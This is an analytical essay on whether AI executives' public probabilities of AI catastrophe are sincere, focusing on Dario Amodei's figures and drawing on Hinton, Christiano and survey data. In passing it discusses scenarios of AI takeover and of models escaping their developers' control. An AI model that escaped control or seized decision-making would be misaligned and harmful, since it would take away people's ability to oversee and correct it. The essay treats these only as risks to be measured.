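# AI executives' stated probabilities of catastrophe as a test of their sincerity

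## What a stated probability of catastrophe is, and why it might test sincerity

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence leads to catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

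Several leaders of AI companies have publicly given such figures. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Elon Musk's at 10% to 20% and Dario Amodei's at 10% to 25%. Both men continue to build the technology, so listeners have wondered whether they mean what they say. Numbers give those listeners something to check, because contradictions are usually clearer between numbers than between speeches.

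Six leaders appear repeatedly in the record. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and still runs it, now called Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Legg wrote down probabilities in 2011, years before the others. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

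### Origin and spread of the term

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in AI. Tim Tyler, a programmer, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the end of the world in general. His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, and the politician Al Gore. Tyler suspected that such people wanted attention and thought that scaring the public might simply be good marketing, a suspicion that AI executives now face too.

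For more than a decade, mostly LessWrong readers and AI researchers used the term as shorthand. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's best-known scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of AI's dangers. In a survey of AI researchers that year, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe outcome within a century was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

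Also in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Altman both signed it, according to The New Indian Express. The statement gave no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who thought it was 50%. We can therefore learn little from their signatures about what either man believed.

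### September 2026

Most of the public first heard the term in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies in a post on X of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10%.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal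 capacity that more senior employees are more worried. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Journalists then put the question to the executives. Shontell interviewed Altman on 11 September. A day later Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and what percentage he would put on it. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that Amodei had answered 25% to a similar question a year earlier. But he told Cooper that he now preferred to talk about good and bad paths, according to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*.

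People doubted these statements for two opposite reasons. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and many readers took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or what Axios called "fear marketing". The marketing theory holds that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger they see, presumably because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Coxon denied that it was a stunt and made nearly the opposite claim, reprinted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, that many executives tone down for the press the fears they voice in private. Amodei gave that view some support in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, where he said the industry had lied for too long about the technology having risks at all.

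An executive's private p(doom) is lower than his public one if the marketing theory is right, and higher if Coxon is right. So a listener who decides only that executives are insincere still doesn't know which way to correct the number.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Anyone can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a few hundred times, but nobody can rerun the century to count how often humans go extinct. What, then, could a 10% chance of extinction mean?

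A stated probability is usually taken to measure how strongly a person believes something. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out this reading in the 1920s and 1930s, and both explained it with bets. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. A woman who would buy the ticket for up to $30, and sell it for anything above $30, believes in rain to a degree of 30%. Her number makes sense even though tomorrow happens only once, as an AI catastrophe would.

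Measuring belief by bets is harder when the bet is on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. This is one reason an outsider who wants to know an executive's degree of belief has to rely so heavily on what the executive says.

A degree of belief can be poorly founded. Hinton's figure is between 10% and 20%, yet he told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are making a wild guess and reporting their "gut feeling". Scribner, who quotes him, adds that no scientific method can determine the odds. Both remarks are good reasons not to treat p(doom) as a measurement of the danger, but they matter much less to a test of sincerity, because a person can report a gut feeling truthfully or falsely.

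### Sincerity, accuracy and consistency

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it. It is accurate if it fits the facts or, for a probability, if it fits the evidence. A set of statements is consistent if one person could believe all of them at once. People often confuse these properties, but statements can easily have one and lack another.

Suppose a man tells his insurer that his cellar floods about once in a hundred years, which he believes because the previous owner told him so. The town's records show eight floods in the last forty years, so his figure is too low by a factor of twenty, even though he is sincere.

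Suppose a spokeswoman for a chemical plant tells every reporter who calls, for five years, that the yearly chance of a serious accident is below 1%. A manager gave her that sentence in her first week, and she privately thinks the chance is closer to 20%. Her public statements are consistent, but she was insincere every time she gave the figure.

Outsiders can't see what an executive believes. They can directly test only whether the executive's statements are consistent, and infer something about sincerity from that. Comparing figures will expose speakers who change their story to suit the occasion, but it will miss a speaker who picked a false number and stuck to it. Accuracy is hard to judge for an event of this kind. If humanity is doing fine in 2050, that will not refute a man who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, since he also gave a 90% chance that humanity would be fine.

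### What a changed figure could mean

Altman's answers in the summer of 2026 show how little anyone can learn from tone. On 30 July a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He said the odds were "very low" but declined to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later Shontell asked him about a 10% chance of extinction. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* reports that he added that whether it was "10 or eight or six", the companies had to take none of those risks.

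Someone who put the probability at 3% all summer could honestly have given both the relaxed-sounding July answer and the grave-sounding September one. So could someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 8% in between.

Numbers leave less room for reinterpretation than words do. If an executive says 25% in the spring and 5% in the autumn, about the same event and the same deadline, he cannot believe both figures now. If he did, he would be willing to pay $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and to sell the same ticket for $5, losing $20 whatever happened. The gap could come from new evidence, careless rounding, a different audience or a different question, and these have very different implications for his honesty.

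A sincere executive should change his stated probability of catastrophe when he learns something relevant, and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a rough idea of how much he must have learned. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. To move from 25% to 5%, he needs evidence that is about six times as likely to appear if the catastrophe won't happen as if it will (19 divided by 3 is 6.3). A person who has seen evidence that strong can usually name it, such as a breakthrough in alignment research or a treaty. If he can't, new evidence looks like a weaker explanation for the change, though beliefs also shift through many small observations that nobody writes down.

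Stated probabilities can differ because of careless rounding, since people who answer by gut feeling tend to give round numbers. A move from 25% to 20% only changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:4, which is too little to justify accusing anyone of insincerity. Reporters round too. Within a few days in September 2026, Shontell put Musk's figure between 10% and 20%, Scribner put it at around 20%, and Axios wrote that he had put the risk "as high as 20%". None of them reported that Musk had changed his mind that week. Anyone who wants to compare figures needs the speaker's exact words and their date.

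An executive may say 25% at a conference on AI policy and 5% to a room of investors. If he is talking about the same event by the same deadline, and he learns nothing important in between, at least one of the figures is not what he believes. The two numbers alone are not enough to tell which figure he believes, or whether he believes either.

People can give different probabilities when asked different questions, without any change in their beliefs. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. According to Nolan, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and the figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

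A stated probability depends on its conditions as much as on the event. Suppose an executive thinks AI companies are equally likely to slow down or race, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if they slow down and 18% if they race. These are conditional probabilities, since each applies only if its condition comes true. His unconditional probability, which covers both cases, is half of 2% plus half of 18%, or 10%. If he gave 2% in one interview, 10% in another and 18% in a third, and the interviewers printed only the numbers, he would seem to keep changing his mind even though his views had stayed the same.

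## What event a figure refers to

An executive who puts the risk from AI at 20% usually doesn't say which outcomes he counts as a catastrophe, whether he includes disasters that people cause with AI's help, how soon the catastrophe has to happen, what he assumes governments and companies will do in the meantime, or whether he has moved his own estimate towards other people's. Without this information, listeners can rarely tell whether two of his figures contradict each other.

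### Outcome, cause, deadline and condition

In September 2026 Axios set Hinton's 10% to 20% beside Amodei's 25%. Hinton's figure was for human extinction, while Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without humanity dying out. So the two numbers don't show that Amodei thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

A broad definition of catastrophe can greatly raise the stated probability. In a study MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in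 2005, so an expert could honestly give such an answer while expecting civilization to continue much as before. IDM also mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that produced an estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI over the whole century.

Axios called "doom" a catch-all, because people use it both for bad actors who turn AI into a weapon and for AI systems that escape human control. An executive might put the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 15% and through AI acting on its own at 2%. If an interviewer asked him how dangerous AI is, 17% and 2% would both be honest answers, depending on what he took the question to mean. The two risks would also justify different conduct. A company can guard against terrorists by checking who its customers are while it goes on building stronger models, but those checks would do nothing about a model that escapes from the company's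 own computers.

Deadlines and conditions can change an answer just as much. In an older survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett questioned people who work on AI safety and governance. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives their median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe as about 10% overall, about 5% within the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent it. A journalist could have truthfully reported any of the three as safety researchers' estimate of the risk.

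Some speakers give figures that assume a particular technology will exist. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of 50% if somebody creates artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he thought there was a 60% chance of somebody creating it, and saw no danger otherwise, his unconditional probability would be 30%.

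### Hinton's two figures

At a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He added that he avoids giving that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% is plausible once he takes everybody's opinions into account.

Hinton can hold both numbers without contradicting himself. The figure above 50% is his own estimate based on the arguments. He lowers it to 10% to 20% because people who disagree with him may have noticed something he missed. If, for example, he gave a weight of one quarter to his own estimate of 50% and three quarters to colleagues whose typical estimate is 5%, the weighted average would be about 16%.

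This makes sincerity harder to test. An executive could say 50% in one interview and 16% in the next without learning anything new about AI, because he took his colleagues' opinions into account only in the second. Both answers would be sincere, but he could also pick whichever suited his audience, and listeners could not tell.

Hinton has also used nearly the same number for different events. In December 2024 he gave 10% to 20% for human extinction within 30 years, according to tportal's *'Otac' umjetne inteligencije*. In 2025 he gave the same range for AI taking over, TechSpot reported. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, a BBC interviewer asked him about AI killing all humans within a decade, and he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate".

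AI could take over without killing everyone, and 30 years leave more time for a disaster than ten. Someone who worked out each answer separately would probably have given three different numbers. Hinton's range looks more like a general expression of how worried he is. That worry can be sincere, but giving the same range for different events isn't good evidence of a steady belief about any one of them.

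### One set of beliefs, three answers

Suppose an executive holds the following beliefs in the autumn of 2026. The four outcomes don't overlap, so he can add their probabilities.

| What happens | By 2036 | 2037 to 2100 | By 2100 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control and everyone dies | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| AI takes control and some people survive | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| People wreck civilization with AI's help, but some survive | 3% | 6% | 9% |
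| A government uses AI to build a permanent dictatorship | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Any of these | 10% | 15% | 25% |

In October a reporter asks him how likely it is that AI leads to a disaster for civilization this century. He adds up the last column and says 25%. In November another reporter asks about the chance that AI takes control from humans this century, and he says 12%. In December a third asks whether AI will kill everyone within ten years, and he says 4%.

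If the newspapers print only the numbers, he seems to have lost most of his fear in two months, although his beliefs never changed.

His answers could still have contradicted each other. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also caused a disaster by 2100, so a consistent person can't give extinction a higher probability than disaster. If he had given 4% for disaster in October and 25% for extinction in December, then either he learned something very alarming in between or at least one answer didn't express what he believed. Listeners can therefore compare answers to different questions when one event includes the other.

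### Paul Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano has been clearer than most people about which event each of his probabilities refers to. At OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots practical. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

On a podcast in spring 2023, Christiano gave probabilities for two different events. He put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10% to 20%, and the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at up to about 50%. Fortune (2023) quoted both figures. *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* (Al-Sibai) had only the 20% in its headline, while The Independent's headline had 50%. Christiano published a list of separate estimates in April 2023 because he had seen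 people misinterpret the podcast figures.

The table compares some of those estimates with what he said in 2026. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | None | 20% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None | None | 22% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 10 years after powerful AI | None | 46% |
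| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans built | None | Nobody tries to prevent it | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Not stated | Fastest possible development | About 50% |

His 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that most humans would die consisted of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. His 46% for an irreversibly damaged future consisted of the 22% for a takeover, the same 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. He warned readers not to treat any of these numbers as precise, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence.

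Christiano gave the September 2026 figures in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026). Two months later he spoke in Toronto at the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the text. He began by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, which he defined as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth, with humans unable to stop them. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he said, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect people to go that fast. But he thought the risk was exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

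Christiano gave 22% in 2023 and a coin flip in 2026, but the coin flip assumed the fastest possible development, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than doubled. In 2023 he had already given about 50% for a takeover that nobody tried to prevent. That condition isn't identical to the 2026 one, but it is close enough that the two 50% figures show no clear change of mind.

His unconditional figures suggest that he did become more worried. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of a takeover by AI that humans built, with no time limit. In September 2026 he gave the same probability for a catastrophic loss of control within three years, so by then he expected much of the danger to come soon.

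In the lecture, he gave no deadline for the coin flip and no number for "exceptionally high". On the first evening he saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months. The next evening he said six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also told the audience that most of them were more likely to die from an AI accident than from any other single cause. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so this implies a lifetime risk from AI of roughly 20% or more.

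On one point, the OpenAI board member stated exactly how his belief had changed, so listeners didn't have to guess from his tone. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier.

### How wording changes researchers' answers

AI Impacts tested different wordings again in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It randomly assigned them differently worded questions about extinction.

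Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. Their median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for the same question with a 100-year deadline. Others estimated the probability that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and that this will cause extinction or a similar loss of power. Their median was 10%.

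The median for the question about losing control is higher than the median for the question about AI advances, but it should be lower or the same. If humans lose control of AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the question about losing control describes a narrower event. No individual contradicted himself, since different people answered each question. But the groups were large and random, so the wording probably produced much of the difference.

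In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that one group of people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A specific story is easier to imagine, so people tend to think it more likely. An executive might therefore honestly say 5% to an interviewer who asks about extinction and 10% to one who first describes humans losing control.

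### Splitting the probability into parts

A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by estimating each step towards the catastrophe separately. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path into four steps. They start from transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Their four probabilities are:

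- p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period;
- p₂, the chance that it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives;
- p₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over;
- p₄, the chance that it can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be flawed, if they were good at the start.

Two paths lead to catastrophe. Either the AI takes over with bad goals, or it takes over with good goals that go wrong later and that it can't correct. Adding the two paths gives

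p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

Someone who knows nothing and assigns 50% to every step gets 12.5% from the path with bad goals and 6.25% from the path where good goals go wrong, or about 19% in total. Someone else might be certain that transformative AI will arrive and assign 30% to a takeover, 30% to bad goals, and 50% to uncorrectable goals, which gives 9% plus 10.5%, or about 20%. Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match figures from Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, but warn readers not to attribute the components to either man.

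These two people would give almost the same answer in an interview, but they should react differently to news. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow and nothing else changed, the person who had set every step at 50% should double his estimate to about 38%, because he had thought there was an even chance that it would never arrive. The woman who was already certain it would arrive should stay at about 20%. If an executive published his probability for each step, listeners would know in advance which news should change his overall number. They could then ask him why if he ignored that news or changed his number without any such news.

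Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert who had given such components. Their formula also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so it can't reproduce the figure given by an executive who mainly fears misuse by terrorists.

### Errors in lists and press reports

Growiec and Prettner took their experts' figures from a list published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. They note that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction this century, and they put both Hinton and Christiano at about 50%. Hinton's 50% was his estimate before he adjusted it for other people's views. The closest figure on Christiano's 2023 list was 46%, for an irreversibly damaged future, and he gave only 20% for most humans dying.

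Another popular online list gives Amodei's figure as 10% to 25%, dated 17 September 2025, but it cites the article in which he said 25%. Anyone who uses the list to build a forecast series (one person's dated probabilities for the same question) would record a range on a day when Amodei gave a single number. If he later repeated the 25% figure, he would wrongly appear to have moved to the top of his range.

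Other errors present two kinds of estimate as a change of mind. In a single answer in June 2024, Hinton gave figures of roughly 50% and 10–20%, and explained that one of them allowed for other people's views. JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) reports these as a drop from roughly 50% in 2023 to 10–20% eighteen months later, so its readers would wrongly conclude that something had reassured him.

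Within days, people were repeating Christiano's 50% estimate without its original condition. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) applied it to a world with effective policies and regulations, which is nearly the reverse of what he said. Even Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures and admires Christiano, wrote of driving the risk "down from 50%", as if that were its present level. Infobae kept the condition, which shows that a short news report can include it.

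A figure from a podcast that Christiano recorded the same month could be misread in a similar way. TheZvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the host's summary that, if nothing slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of having superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is the probability that AI will be able to overthrow the government, so the probability that it actually does so must be lower.

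Some reports credit Jacob Coxon with a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, but that figure is easier to trace to Evan Hubinger's reply. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes Coxon only as warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, without a probability. Hubinger's ten-year period ends in September 2036. Combining the two statements as "a 10% chance by 2030" more than doubles the yearly risk. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

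## Dario Amodei's figures, 2023 to 2026

Amodei has given figures for the risk of catastrophe more often than most heads of AI companies. From 2023 to 2025, his figures were between 10% and 25%. In September 2026, he told CNN that he found it more useful to compare a safe path with a dangerous one, and he gave no overall figure.

### The figures of 2023

Journalists usually quote a range of 10% to 25%, which comes from an October 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast hosted by a venture capitalist. Amodei was estimating the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. He set no deadline, and he included both failures of the AI itself and misuse of it by people, organizations or countries. A ruinous war fought with AI weapons could therefore count, even if the weapons worked as their operators intended.

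CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, published what appears to be a report of this interview. It listed both kinds of danger but gave only the top of his range, 25%, as the chance of catastrophe.

Measured in odds, the top of Amodei's range is three times the bottom. He may simply have been admitting that he couldn't be precise, but listeners can't detect modest changes in a belief reported this loosely. He could have moved from 12% to 22% over the following year and truthfully repeated the same answer.

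Three months before the podcast, he gave a slightly narrower range in an on-stage interview with Fortune's Jeremy Kahn at the magazine's Brainstorm Tech conference. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) quotes him as seeing a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He was vaguer about what might go wrong than he would be on the podcast, and the two ranges are too close to suggest that he changed his mind.

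Kahn also asked what made Claude different from its competitors. According to the transcript in Fortune (2023), Amodei replied that Anthropic had designed it to be safe and controllable, and that many early customers were businesses that didn't want a model to do anything unpredictable. So he warned an audience of possible customers about AI and recommended his own product as the controllable kind. This is consistent both with the theory that such warnings are marketing and with his having founded a safety-minded company because he was worried.

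### Two years of repetition

In November 2024 Amodei told a conference that the AI models of the day "are not smart enough… not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk to people (Fortune, 2024), but added that the technology was changing quickly. His remarks are compatible with his earlier estimate of 10% to 25%, which covered systems that nobody had built yet.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes from three of the long essays Amodei wrote in this period. He predicts that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and argues that companies in democracies need better models than China's. He doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe in any of the quoted passages.

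In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said Amodei was "on the record" at 10% to 25%, and explained the figure as the chance that AI wipes out the human species. Axios was repeating his answer from a 2023 podcast interview, where he had included disasters that most people would survive. Listing the column as a new forecast would therefore count that interview twice.

### The Axios summit of September 2025

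Amodei gave a new figure on 17 September 2025, at an Axios summit in Washington. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, asked for his p(doom) in front of an audience interested in policy. "I really hate that term," Amodei said. He then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and "really, really well" at 75%.

Journalists disagreed about what Amodei had predicted. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI goes wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a society-ending disaster and included AI being badly misused. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentioned job losses and security risks. Depending on the outlet, readers could think he was forecasting human extinction or something like a severe recession.

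Amodei's two percentages, 25% and 75%, add up to 100%. If he meant them literally, "really, really badly" must include every outcome short of a triumph, even a merely disappointing one. More likely, he was speaking loosely and ignoring the outcomes in between. Either way, the 25% is a poor estimate of the chance of extinction.

The single figure of 25% did not necessarily mean that Amodei had become more worried. Axios wrote in its report from the summit that he had given 25% before, although its column three months earlier had put him at 10% to 25%. If he had believed 25% all along, he needed no new evidence. If his belief in 2023 was 17.5%, the middle of the range, then by Bayes's rule he needed evidence only about 1.6 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and two years of faster progress could easily have supplied it.

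### Danger without a number

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that a competent security official would probably call this the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

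That strong statement ranks the threat against other threats but gives no probability of disaster. TheZvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* called Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Even if Amodei's themes and proposals had stayed the same, his 25% estimate may have changed.

A month later he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he wondered whether the distance between the good ending and "some of the subtle bad endings" was relatively small. He compared the difference to eating or not eating a particular fruit in a garden, according to a transcript of The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: 'We Don't Know if the Models Are Conscious'*. So he was already thinking about choices that lead to different outcomes seven months before he recommended that CNN's viewers do the same.

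Oprah Winfrey came closest to asking about extinction directly. In The Oprah Podcast's *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact*, also from 2026, she read out a question she had asked Claude to write. Reading from it, she told Amodei he had said there was a "meaningful chance" of his technology causing human extinction, and asked how he could justify racing to build it.

Amodei didn't dispute the premise, though his published figures had been for broader events. He said he was taking a very zoomed-out view when he made such statements, and that the Industrial Revolution had also led to powerful weapons but had been worth it. He compared AI to a train that people could steer but not stop, and said Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk, "hopefully to zero". Zero was his goal, so it doesn't belong in the series as a forecast.

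### The CNN interview

Anderson Cooper, who had interviewed Amodei for CBS News ten months earlier, interviewed him again on 12 September 2026. That morning, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. Jacob Coxon had resigned earlier that week, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% had been widely reported.

When Cooper asked about AI killing all humans, Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He did not say whether he agreed with Coxon's claim that executives play down their private fears. On the percentage, he said he "used to talk in that kind of way" about unconditional probabilities because it was an easy way to express himself, but now found it more illuminating to ask which paths lead to good outcomes and which to bad ones. He said the chance of something going wrong was "very low"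 on the right paths and could be "even higher than that" on the wrong ones.

He meant 10% by "that". He had just said that a statement like "it's a 10% chance" makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice". He was giving an example of the kind of statement he wanted to avoid, and he probably chose 10% because many people were discussing Hubinger's figure that week. Someone skimming the transcript could mistake the 10% for his own new estimate, down from 25%.

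News outlets punctuated one of his remarks differently, which changes its meaning. In The Tribune and NDTV Profit (2026), he says in a single sentence that he used to give such probabilities because they easily conveyed his view that things might go wrong, "but it's not all that high". The last words there seem to describe what he meant in earlier years. NDTV made them a separate sentence, so he seems to tell Cooper that the overall risk is not all that high now.

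If NDTV's report is right, Amodei gave Cooper an overall estimate, though only in words. "Not all that high" might mean 5% to one listener and 25% to another, so it would add little to the series of figures.

Cooper had asked about the death of all humans, but Amodei answered about things going wrong. He then said that if the companies go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", and the probability of things going wrong becomes very high again. A dictator with powerful AI might oppress billions of people without killing everyone. Amodei was evidently still using a broad definition of catastrophe, as he had in 2023.

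In the following weeks he spoke at a Salesforce conference, the UN Security Council and the White House. CEOInterviews.AI's *Dario Amodei* collects quotations from his recent appearances. In one he says the world is "right to be afraid" and describes a narrow path between an accident and too much concentrated power. He gives no percentage in any of the quotations.

| Date | Questioner and audience | Event | Answer |
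|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jeremy Kahn, business conference | "This will go wrong" | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| October 2023 | Logan Bartlett, technology podcast | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, including misuse | 10% to 25% |
| September 2025 | Jim VandeHei, summit in Washington | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| 2026 | Oprah Winfrey, general audience | Human extinction | No number |
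| September 2026 | Anderson Cooper, television news | Asked about AI killing all humans, answered about "something going wrong" | "Very low" on the right paths, possibly above 10% on the wrong ones |

### Whether the old and new answers fit together

Amodei's two paths and his old single number are connected by a simple formula. If q is the chance that the world takes the right path, a the risk on that path, and b the risk on the wrong path, then the overall probability of catastrophe is

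P = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

He gave no numbers for q, a or b. Solving the formula for q gives q = (b − P) / (b − a). This illustration assumes that a is 2% and b is 40%. If his overall figure, P, is still 25%, he must put the chance of the right path at 15/38, or about 39%. If P has fallen to 10%, he must put it at 30/38, or about 79%.

At 39%, Amodei would expect companies and governments to fail, and at 79% he would expect them to succeed. He could have given Cooper the same answer in either case. With these values of a and b, that answer fits any overall risk from 2% to 40%, depending on q.

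The assumed 40% matters too. The table keeps a at 2% and varies the risk on the wrong path.

| Risk on the wrong path | Chance of the right path if the total is 25% | Chance of the right path if the total is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Impossible | 38% |
| 40% | 39% | 79% |
| 80% | 71% | 90% |

In the first row, a total of 25% is impossible because an average of 2% and 15% can't be higher than 15%. So Amodei would have contradicted his 2025 figure if he had told Cooper that the risk was 15% even on the wrong path. He said only that it could be higher than 10%, which is consistent with his 2025 figure and with much higher or lower ones.

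The same formula covers the danger of going too slowly, because b can be the average risk across several wrong paths. If racing accounts for three quarters of the probability of a wrong path and carries a 35% risk, and moving too slowly accounts for the other quarter and carries a 55% risk, then b is again 40%.

Amodei's other remarks don't give a value for q, and an outsider who estimated one from them would again be guessing his belief from his tone. He told Cooper that each of the three steps in his plan was harder than the one before. The first is for companies to admit independent evaluators, the second is for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of development, and the third is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warned that "we may not succeed" with the last two, which suggests that q is well below 100%, but he also said that the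 support of Altman and Musk within hours gave him some optimism.

### What the new answer adds and what it leaves out

Amodei has a good argument for talking about paths. If he says only that the risk is 25%, nobody can tell whether slowing down would help. The risk might be 25% whatever anyone does, in which case his essay served no purpose. Or it might be 2% with cooperation and 40% without it, in which case cooperation would be worth almost any commercial sacrifice. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know the difference in risk between the two paths more than it needs to know the overall risk.

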